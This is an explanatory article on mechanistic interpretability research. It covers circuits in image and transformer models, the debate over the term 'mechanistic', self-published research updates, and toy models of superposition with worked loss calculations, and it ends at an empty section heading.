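# Mechanistic interpretability as a research programme: toy models, circuit reports and the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks

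## What it means to reverse-engineer a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by finding its working parts and showing how they combine. Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the term and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of articles about a network that classifies photographs. Since 2021 most of the work has been on language models, and the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind run two of the best-known teams. The field is small. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on the strand that tries to recover a model's internal algorithm.

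A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called parameters or weights, come from training. A program starts them at random values and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction reduces the error on example data. In a simple network, each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. In symbols, it turns inputs x₁, …, xₙ into max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Anyone who has the weights can recompute every neuron's output, or activation, for any input.

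The weights do not come with an explanation, though. Developers choose the data, the error measure and the layout of the layers, but as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they do not design the mechanisms that training produces. A developer can therefore list every multiplication that led a network to label a photograph "dog" and still not know why those multiplications amount to recognising a dog.

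### Source code that never existed

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares reverse-engineering a neural network to recovering human-readable source code from only a compiled binary, the machine instructions that a processor runs. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) extends the analogy. The network's parameters correspond to the binary, its architecture to the processor, its activations to the program's memory, and a neuron, or some combination of neurons, to a variable.

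Olah takes reverse engineering seriously because a network has too many possible inputs to test one at a time. Even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels can take 2²⁵⁶ forms, roughly 10⁷⁷. People who reverse-engineer ordinary software face input spaces just as large and often succeed anyway, because the code is a finite description of what happens on every input. A network's weights are finite too, even if there are hundreds of billions of them. But a reader can't interpret a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y represent. Olah concluded that finding the network's variables is arguably the central task of the field.

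The comparison has limits. Somebody wrote the source code behind a binary, so a reverse engineer is trying to recover something that once existed and made sense to its author. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) said that training a network goes straight from an objective to parameters, with "never anything like source code in the middle". A researcher who writes a readable account of a network therefore has no original to check it against, and a short account may not exist. Programmers and hardware also favour memory layouts in which one byte holds one thing, whereas many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

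In the same talk, Olah guessed that any interesting network is probably harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, would be for someone who knew nothing about it. That would make the task very hard, but Olah stressed that very hard does not mean impossible.

### Features, directions and circuits

A *feature*, the counterpart of a variable, is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. Researchers usually assume that a feature is a *direction* in the network's activations, meaning a fixed set of weights, one for each neuron in a layer. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8. If the neurons' activations are 3 and 4, the feature's strength is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of zero on every other neuron.

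The definition of a feature is not fully settled. In the 2022 note, Olah considered several definitions and was not happy with any of them. "A property that people can articulate" excludes properties that humans do not understand. "Any function of the input" is too broad, since it gives a detector for cats-or-cars the same standing as a detector for cars. Olah preferred to define features as the independent units into which a network's representation divides, but conceded that this was fuzzier.

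The idea of a direction also needed revision. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah wrote that the team's earlier definition of a "linear" representation had conflated two claims, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Only the second still seemed essential to Olah. If a model represented midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days of the week might be one continuous feature with several dimensions, and most existing methods would still work. If features did not add, researchers would have to reconsider basic questions, including how to think about weights.

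A *polysemantic neuron* responds to several apparently unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first essay in its series, describes the standard example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues could find no subtle property that these share. Such neurons make weights hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Olah and colleagues suspected superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons, after they saw the network spread a car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

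In *Zoom In*, a *circuit* is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Later authors use the word more loosely for any subset of a network's components and connections that they say carries out one behaviour.

Olah and colleagues built three claims out of this vocabulary and called them speculative:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
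- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
- Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The authors called this universality.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" modelled its three speculative claims about neural networks on Theodor Schwann's 1839 claims about cells. One of Schwann's claims, about how cells form, turned out to be badly wrong.

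Their best case was a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. Images that the researchers optimised from scratch to excite these neurons contained curves, as did the photographs that excited them most. The neurons also responded to synthetic curves, but only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners. As the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron in the family stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond.

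The remaining arguments were based on the weights. Each curve detector is excited by simpler curve detectors with a similar orientation, through strong positive weights arranged along the shape of the curve, and inhibited by those with the opposite orientation. The later neurons that take input from curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other things that contain curves. Finally, the team set all the weights by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

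The handwritten version could have failed, which makes it hard to dismiss this work as a set of suggestive pictures. The essay acknowledged that many smaller weights were unexplained and that some rare kind of image might excite the neurons for another reason. Curves are also an easy case. In a four-layer circuit for dog heads, separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other and then merge. This circuit suggests that the approach also works in later layers, though the essay examined it in less depth.

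*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* offered only what it called anecdotal evidence for universality. Curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, had turned up in four image architectures, AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Both are low-level features, the kind one would most expect networks to share. In a later interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah went further and described networks learning the same weights between the same neurons. If universality holds, researchers can build something like a periodic table of features and use it across models; otherwise, they must pick a few important models to study and hope that these stop changing every year.

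### From image networks to transformers

Several of the people behind the 2020 articles moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. These models use an architecture called the transformer, which has its own components.

A transformer receives text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of around 50,000. "Ralph" may be one token after a space, while at the start of a paragraph it splits into "R" and "alph". A table of embeddings turns each token into a vector. This is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

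Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several *attention heads*, which work in parallel. For position i, a head assigns a share of attention Aᵢⱼ to each position j up to and including i, and then adds to the residual stream at i the vector

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and W_V and W_O are matrices that training has set. Another pair of matrices, W_Q and W_K, determines the shares. So where a head looks and what it brings back are separate matters, and a researcher can study them one at a time. Elhage and colleagues call them the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

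MLP layers alternate with the attention layers and process each position separately. Their hidden units are called *MLP neurons*, and there are typically four for every dimension of the residual stream. After the last layer, an *unembedding* matrix W_U converts the residual stream into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

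Since layers only add to the stream, its final value is a sum, and researchers can ask how much each component contributed to a given logit. The components have to share the stream's dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLP neurons in the layers so far outnumber those dimensions by a hundred to one. The stream's individual coordinates have no particular meaning, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix to match, would give exactly the same model. But each MLP neuron passes through its own nonlinear function, which gives some reason to expect features to line up with single neurons.

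Elhage and colleagues began with models small enough to write out in full. With no layers, a transformer is W_U W_E, the embedding followed by the unembedding, and it can learn only which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). With one attention layer, the model expands into a sum of one term for the direct path from embedding to unembedding and one for each head. Each head's term works as a table of "skip-trigrams", rules saying that if token A appeared earlier and the present token is B, C becomes more likely.

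The tables also explain some mistakes. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it stores where to look separately from what to predict. With two attention layers, heads can build on the output of earlier heads. In such models the team found *induction heads*, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Olah later restated these results in terms of features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), where a copying head turns the feature "X is here" into the feature "say X".

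"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares understanding its one-layer model to understanding a large database. The algorithm was no longer a mystery, but a single expanded table had about 2.5 billion entries, far too many for anyone to hold in mind. The paper also left MLP layers out of these models, partly because the researchers had had much less success with them, and it describes this as a major weakness.

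### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three stages. Researchers decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions. The work on curve detectors fits this scheme. The parts were single neurons, and researchers used optimised images and photographs to describe what they did, then tested the description with handwritten weights.

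Decomposition was easy there because the neurons happened to be good units to analyse. Often neurons and attention heads are not, because a single component may serve several functions or share one function with many others. A poor decomposition undermines the later steps, since a part that does several unrelated jobs has no description that is both simple and true.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes between describing what causes a component to activate and describing what its activation does to the rest of the network. A neuron that activates on French text might make the model write French, or it might do something else. In validation, researchers treat the description as a hypothesis that could be wrong. The aids that Sharkey and colleagues discuss include benchmarks and "model organisms", which are networks that many researchers study closely, as biologists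 do with the fruit fly.

Concept-based interpretability works in the opposite direction from reverse-engineering. Researchers start with a concept they already have in mind and look for the component that represents it, often with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations. Probes take little compute to train, but they need carefully chosen data and detect only correlations, so a probe can find information about a sentence's truth in a layer even if the network never uses that information.

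Interpretability projects differ in how much of a network they try to explain. Bereska and Gavves, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), describe the full goal as a complete specification of what the network computes, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. A more modest project explains only one behaviour, such as how a model continues a repeated sequence. An even more modest project detects one property, such as whether the model represents a statement as false, which may not require explaining the mechanism.

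Each of these needs different evidence. A detector has to be right often enough on new cases. An account of one behaviour has to predict what happens when someone alters the parts it identifies. Only something close to the full goal supports a claim of absence, such as the claim that a network contains no harmful routine that some unusual input would trigger. In the 2023 talk, Olah worried that behaviour nobody has seen could suddenly appear as long as features remain tangled together. Olah planned to understand small portions rigorously and grow outward from them. By the end of 2025, however, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described how the Google DeepMind team had dropped complete understanding as its aim.

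### The quarrel over "mechanistic"

The word "mechanistic" does not show which of these projects a researcher has in mind. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of it. In the strictest, research is mechanistic if it identifies causes inside the network that explain how inputs lead to outputs. A looser use covers any study of a model's internals. The other two uses are social. "Mechanistic" can mean work by one community, or all interpretability research, now that the label attracts students and grants.

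Their explanation starts with Olah, who wanted a word to distinguish circuits from saliency maps. These maps highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output, and they were facing growing criticism at the time. The contrast made sense in computer vision. But researchers in natural language processing had been analysing neurons, attention patterns and hidden states since about 2016, and had run their own workshop on the subject since 2018. When the circuits researchers moved to language, many did not know they were joining an existing field.

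The boundaries that resulted can be odd. Neel Nanda's 2022 guide to the field counted activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another, as mechanistic, and did not count the paper to which it credited the technique. (Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique to still earlier work.)

Some researchers have tried to define "mechanistic" more strictly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the term for explanations that concern the model itself, refer to things present in it, trace causes from end to end, and could turn out false. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that an end-to-end requirement would exclude most of the early work, including the work on induction heads, because an induction head accounts for only part of the computation from input to output. In practice, readers still have to check whether work described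 as "mechanistic" tested a causal claim.

### Papers, updates and lab meetings

The community also publishes in an unusual way. *Zoom In* appeared in Distill, an online machine-learning journal known for interactive articles, as part of what Distill called an "experimental format" of invited short pieces and critical commentary. The journal sent ordinary submissions to outside reviewers, made the reviews of published articles public, and let readers raise problems afterwards. It sometimes ran invited content without peer review and labelled it clearly.

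Distill's volunteer editors stopped work in July 2021 because they were worn out. They had often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early article. Their explanation of the decision (Distill, 2021) also argued against journals. Self-publication is faster and allows new formats, and the editors thought that colleagues who read a draft informally often give better feedback than overworked referees. They accepted that journal review can filter out bad papers and push groups at different institutions to answer one another's criticism, but doubted that it does so efficiently.

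Anthropic's team has self-published in this way since that December on a website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, which holds long papers and short progress reports called "Circuits Updates". Since at least Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), the reports have included a request to treat the results like "those of a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting. The request still appeared in *Circuits Updates* when Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) briefly described an improved tool for reading concepts out of a model's middle layers and linked to the code. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted the format in April 2024, including the comparison to a lab meeting, and added that it expected to be wrong about at least some of what it had written.

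Some results that a journal would probably never print reach other researchers this way. In January 2024 Anthropic proposed "ghost grads", an extra training term meant to revive the dead units of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. By April Google DeepMind had tried it, found that it did worse than the existing remedy, and published a modification that made it competitive. Outsiders can also check the larger claims. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, rebuilt one of Anthropic's 2025 methods and got consistent figures.

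Anthropic has also used the updates to report problems with its own work. In July 2024, two and a half years after publishing a paper that many people had built on, the team wrote that the paper's skip-trigram tables had been "quite fiddly to reproduce", because they depended on subtle details of training. In the best runs between 25 and 75 per cent of the entries were interpretable, and the team advised being suspicious of any table in which less than about 10 per cent were.

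Publishing without peer review leaves readers to judge for themselves how far to trust each note, and it also disadvantages researchers outside the circle. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023 most of this research circulated on blogs, forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, where many language-processing researchers never saw it. Those who did see it complained of reinvented methods and missing citations. A referee from natural language processing could have quickly pointed the authors to five years of earlier work, though a referee would probably not have retrained the 2021 models to check the tables.

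## Toy models of superposition

The researchers who reverse-engineered InceptionV1's curve detectors suspected superposition but could not check for it, because they would have needed a list of the features in a real network, which nobody has. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues avoided this problem by generating artificial data with features they had defined themselves. They trained very small networks to represent the data in fewer dimensions than there were features, then examined which features the networks kept and how they arranged them.

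### Compressing and restoring sparse features

Each input is a list x of n numbers, called features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A high S makes the features *sparse*, which reflects a belief that most properties of real data are absent most of the time. For example, few tokens in a body of text refer to Martin Luther King. The features also differ in importance, which the experimenters set with a weight Iᵢ for each feature.

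The network first computes h = Wx, a vector with m dimensions, where m is smaller than n. Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction of feature i, so h is the sum of the directions, each scaled by its feature's value. The network then tries to restore the input as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b holds one constant, or bias, per feature. The same matrix does both jobs, so to read feature i the network measures how far h points along Wᵢ. Training minimises the squared error weighted by importance, Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², over many inputs.

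The ReLU turns out to matter a great deal. For a version of the network without it, Elhage and colleagues write the loss, up to a constant factor, as

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second is interference, which grows as directions overlap. In a linear network, the interference from an extra overlapping feature always cancels the gain, so the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, and a single feature i active at value 1, the interference term becomes Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)². The ReLU removes negative overlaps, so they add no error, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive overlaps too. Most of the remaining error comes from inputs with several active features, which are rare when features are sparse.

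When a network has only two dimensions for five features, the number it stores depends on how sparse the features are. If every feature is always active, the network stores the two most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stores four features as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon.

### Two features in one dimension

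The smallest case, with two features and one hidden dimension, is simple enough to work out by hand. The features are equally important, and each is active with probability p. When active, a feature is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Since there is only one hidden dimension, h is a single number.

One option is to store the features in opposite directions, with weights 1 and −1 and no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is active, both outputs are correct. For example, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.6 give h = −0.6 and outputs of 0 and 0.6. If both features are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. For example, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2 give h = 0.4 and outputs of 0.4 and 0, each wrong by 0.2. The total squared error is twice the square of the smaller value. That square averages 1/6, so the error averages 1/3 when both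 features are active. Both are active with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

The other option is to keep only the first feature. The network then restores x₁ perfectly, and the best constant output for x₂ is its mean, p/2, which the bias can supply. The expected loss is the variance of x₂, which is its mean square minus its squared mean, or p/3 − p²/4.

Sharing the dimension gives a lower loss than dedicating it to one feature when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, or when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.0033 with sharing and 0.0308 with a dedicated dimension, about nine times as much. At p = 1, when both features are always active, the loss is 0.333 with sharing and 0.083 with a dedicated dimension.

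The two loss curves cross at p = 4/7. As p rises past that value, the slope of the lower curve drops from 8/21 to 1/21, and the better pair of weights jumps from (1, −1) to (1, 0). Elhage and colleagues call this kind of jump a *phase change*, by analogy with water freezing. They trained networks of this size over a grid of settings. The second feature's importance ranged from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and the share of inputs on which each feature was active ranged from 100 to 1 per cent. The second feature was either left out, represented in the opposite direction to the first, or given the dimension to itself, and the boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp.

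The calculation compares only two candidates, but training can produce others. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind gave an exact solution for the case without biases and found an arrangement that the team had missed. When features are dense and both are important, the two weights can settle at about 1/√2 each. The network then stores the sum of the features and assigns half of it to each. In the example above, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for keeping one feature and guessing the other. Redwood Research, a non-profit that repeated the grid experiment, found that the diagram looked quite different when other activation functions replaced the ReLU.

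*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar example in which each feature is either on or off. It shows that the best linear readout of two features stored in opposite directions explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU readout becomes almost perfect as the features get rarer. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that the network stores and could recover.

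### Triangles, pentagons and adversarial examples

To measure how much room a feature takes up in a larger network, Elhage and colleagues define its *dimensionality* as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has D = 1. In an opposite pair, each feature overlaps fully with itself and with its partner, which gives 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three directions at 120 degrees have overlaps of −1/2 with one another, so each has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

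The team trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As the features became sparser, the number stored per dimension stayed at one, then at two over a wide range of sparsity, rather than rising smoothly. When the team plotted the dimensionality of each feature, the points clustered at particular fractions, each of which corresponded to a regular shape.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
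|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons that repel one another would settle on the surface of a sphere. The resemblance comes from the loss formula. If the network represents a fixed number of features at length 1, with no biases, only the interference term can change, and minimising it means spreading points over a sphere. In a 30-dimensional network, the features form many small shapes in perpendicular subspaces rather than one large shape, so features in different shapes do not interfere. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was "too elegant to be true" of networks in general and was at least partly a quirk of their set-up.

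Superposition also makes these networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network go wrong. Without superposition, output i depends only on input i, but with it, row i of the matrix WᵀW also has small entries for other features, so an attacker can shift output i by nudging all of those features at once. Elhage and colleagues limited attacks to a tenth of the average input's length and calculated the most harmful direction. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

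The dimensionality formula suggests why. The best attack of length λ on output i shifts the number entering its ReLU by λ times the length of row i of WᵀW. If the stored features have length 1, the square of that row's length is 1/Dᵢ. An attack on a feature in an opposite pair can therefore do about twice the squared damage of an attack on a feature with its own dimension. This does not establish how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, and the team was reluctant to guess because other theories explain them without it. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition in the toy networks, but removed it completely only when the attacks reached 80 per cent of the input's length.

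### Computing with shared neurons

The networks described so far only store and recover features, but real layers also have to compute new ones. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a network to output the absolute value of each feature, with inputs now between −1 and 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious method uses two neurons per feature, and with three features and six neurons the network learned this method. They then trained a network with 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. When the features were sparse enough, neurons each responded to several features, and the network approximated more absolute values than it had neurons.

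In one such network, some neurons carried two features with unequal weights. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂) and passes half of the result to the first output and twice the result to the second. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the neuron's value is ½. The second output correctly receives 1, and the first wrongly receives ¼. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the neuron's value is 2. The first output correctly receives 1, but the second wrongly receives 4. Another neuron cancels this large error by strongly inhibiting the second output whenever x₁ is positive, and the final ReLU turns the resulting negative number into zero. The unequal weights therefore put most of the interference in one direction, where the network can cancel it, and little in the other.

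Based on this experiment, Elhage and colleagues proposed that the neural networks used in practice may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser networks. Theorists have since studied the limits of such simulation.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that receives n on/off features, only a few of them active at once, and must compute the logical AND of every pair. The simplest approach uses one neuron per pair, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which takes about n²/2 neurons. The paper's construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and sets its bias to −1, so that it fires when at least two of its inputs are active. The average of the neurons connected to both A and B then approximates "A and B". Other active features set off a few of those neurons by accident, but averaging dilutes their effect. For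 a fixed error tolerance ε, the number of neurons grows only as a power of log n. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as √n.

These results describe what happens as n becomes very large, and the savings may not appear at smaller n. The bound for inputs that are not in superposition is proportional to (log n)⁸/ε². For a million features, Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ n)⁸ is already about 25 billion. An error tolerance ε of 0.2 multiplies that by 25, to more than 600 billion, whereas one neuron per pair would take 500 billion neurons. The bound's constant factor could change this comparison either way, but the theorem does not show that a layer of realistic size would benefit.

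Errors also build up when one such layer feeds another. Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers to reduce these errors, and argue that a network of width d can then imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5 and considerable depth.

Their most awkward result for interpretability is a proof that a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND from a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports that, in small networks built for the same AND task, freezing the first layer at random values and training the rest still produced a similar pattern of readout weights. A probe that can read "A and B" from a layer therefore doesn't show that the network learned to compute it.

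Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, used a counting argument to prove a lower bound on the width a network needs to compute in superposition. Suppose that one architecture must be able, with suitable weights, to produce N outputs in any order. There are N! orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(N!) bits, or about 18 million bits for a million outputs. A layer of width w has w² weights, so if the depth and the number of bits per weight are fixed, w must be at least about √(N log N). The same bound holds for pairwise ANDs. Adler and Shavit also built networks that come close to it. Storing N features, with few active at a time, takes only about log N dimensions, so computing in superposition takes exponentially more dimensions than storing.

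Hänni and colleagues' construction seems to break this limit, since it computes about n²/2 ANDs with roughly √n neurons. Shi and colleagues explain that the two results are about different tasks. Hänni and colleagues compute one fixed list of ANDs, while Adler and Shavit require an architecture that can compute any list, so its weights must also encode which list was chosen. A network that computes a single specialised function can be much smaller than Adler and Shavit's bound.

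### A trained example, challenged and repaired

Theorems of this kind show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues published a trained network with 50 neurons that appeared to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse features. If a network computes 50 of them perfectly and outputs zero for the rest, its loss on each neglected feature averages 1/6 (relative to how often the feature is active), so its average loss over all 100 is 0.0833. The trained network's loss was lower.

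In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026; argument first posted in June 2025), Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues traced the advantage to an accident of the design. The network had a direct path around its neurons, and it represented the 100 inputs as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. Those directions were not quite perpendicular, so the direct path leaked a little of each input into the other outputs. This is equivalent to changing the target from ReLU(x) to ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M records the leaks. The neurons could lower the loss by correcting for the leaks, without computing any extra ReLUs.

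Several experiments supported this account. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. A network trained with the leaks fell back to that level as soon as training continued without them, so the leaks had not simply helped training to find a better solution. Larger random leaks gave a larger advantage, up to a point. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully reconstruct what the network was doing, which is presumably why the title includes the word "probably".

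Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on both the original network and the critique, then helped to repair the example. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the direct path and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Higher powers give large errors more weight. For example, an error of 1 on one feature and none on another has almost the same total squared error as an error of 0.7 on both (1 against 0.98), but about twice the total when the errors are raised to the fourth power (1 against 0.48). With squared error, the network computed only half the features. With the fourth power, and with every other exponent above 2 that they tried, it computed all 100 about equally well.

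The network's method was fairly simple. Each feature activated its own set of five to seven neurons, each neuron belonged to the sets of ten to twelve features, and the output layer identified a feature by which set was active. When the researchers moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. They also rebuilt the network from its list of sets and three numbers. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the original's, compared with about 28 times for computing only half the features.

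This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but the result depends heavily on which measure of error the experimenter chooses. Language models are trained on a different one, cross-entropy, and we can't tell from the toy network which solution it would favour. The toy network's outputs are also systematically too small, because shrinking them limits the leakage between features.

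### Interference weights

Superposition affects the connections between features as well as the features themselves. In the two-feature example, the matrix WᵀW, which gives the effect of each input feature on each output before the ReLU, is

[ 1  −1 ]
[ −1  1 ]

The task requires no connection between the two features, but the entries that connect them are as large as the entries it does require. These connecting entries exist only because the features share a dimension. If they could be set to zero without changing anything else, the loss would fall from p²/3 to zero. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections *interference weights* in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

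They trained two networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random starting points. The useful connections were strongly positive in both. The interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other, much like a pattern Anthropic had noticed earlier in a small language model. Size alone was almost enough to separate the two kinds of weight in these networks. The team then built a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, in which the sizes overlapped. Discarding small weights in that case would remove some useful connections and leave some interference.

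A more principled test is to delete one connection at a time and see whether the loss rises. That works in a toy network, but a language model with ten million features has 10¹⁴ possible connections between pairs of them, and the team worried that a full account might need billions of features. Measures that take less computation, such as a connection's average effect, were fairly good at identifying the connections that mattered most for the loss but worse at finding all the real ones.

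Olah, Turner and Conerly described the note as very preliminary and asked readers to place low confidence in its claims. They suggest that interference weights, which would remain even with a perfect list of features, may be the main bottleneck to understanding a model's circuits in general. Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt, largely to avoid these weights. The team thought safety work could probably ignore interference weights, but was not fully convinced. The weights may also help to cause adversarial examples.

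### Superposition and model size

The prediction error, or loss, of language models falls roughly as a power of their size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a modified version of the 2022 network to ask whether superposition could explain this. Their features vary in frequency, as words do. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a standard training term that pulls weights towards zero. Reversing the term pushes each feature's vector towards length 1.

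With weak superposition, the network stores only the most common features, and the loss comes from the ones it omits. The loss then follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between them. When many directions share m dimensions as evenly as possible, their average squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. The loss scaled this way for many frequency distributions, but it fell faster than 1/m when the frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α with α above about 1.5.

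Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of open language models, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as its direction. Squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. After they subtracted a part of the loss that does not depend on model size, the rest fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04), fairly close to the exponent of −1 that the toy network predicts.

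The match is suggestive but does not establish the cause. The directions for more than 50,000 tokens cannot all be perpendicular in a few thousand dimensions, so some overlap in the unembedding matrix is unavoidable and is little evidence of how the layers in between represent concepts. Deeper layers also contribute to the loss, and Liu and colleagues had to assume that their share shrinks at a similar rate. Other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/m, though under different conditions. As Shi and colleagues point out, a stronger test would be to change the interference in a model and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

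### Features chosen by the experimenter

The 2022 result showed that ordinary training can put a toy network's features into superposition, and that this lowers the loss when the features are sparse enough. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research all reproduced parts of the result, and the two-feature calculation shows why it had to come out roughly as it did. It is harder to establish whether a language model resembles the toy network in the ways that matter.

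The main experiments use independent features, but features in real data often occur together, as fur, ears and eyes do in photographs of animals. Elhage and colleagues also tested some features that occur together and some that never do. The networks put features that occur together at right angles if there was room and in similar directions if there was not. With even less room, they merged the features into one direction, losing the information that distinguished them. Someone who did not already know the features would have trouble telling a merged pair from a single feature. Features that never occur together tended to end up in opposite directions.

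A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition either. If a network stores two features in two dimensions, at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which networks had enough neurons to give each feature its own, but some neurons still became polysemantic because several features happened to start out closest to the same neuron.

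Elhage and colleagues expected superposition, and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, to carry over to real networks, but they were much less sure about the geometry. They could count the features their toy networks stored because they had specified them before training. In a language model, researchers have to find the features first, and the usual tools for that, such as sparse autoencoders, are already built on the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions from a much larger set.

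## Whether real networks store features in superposition

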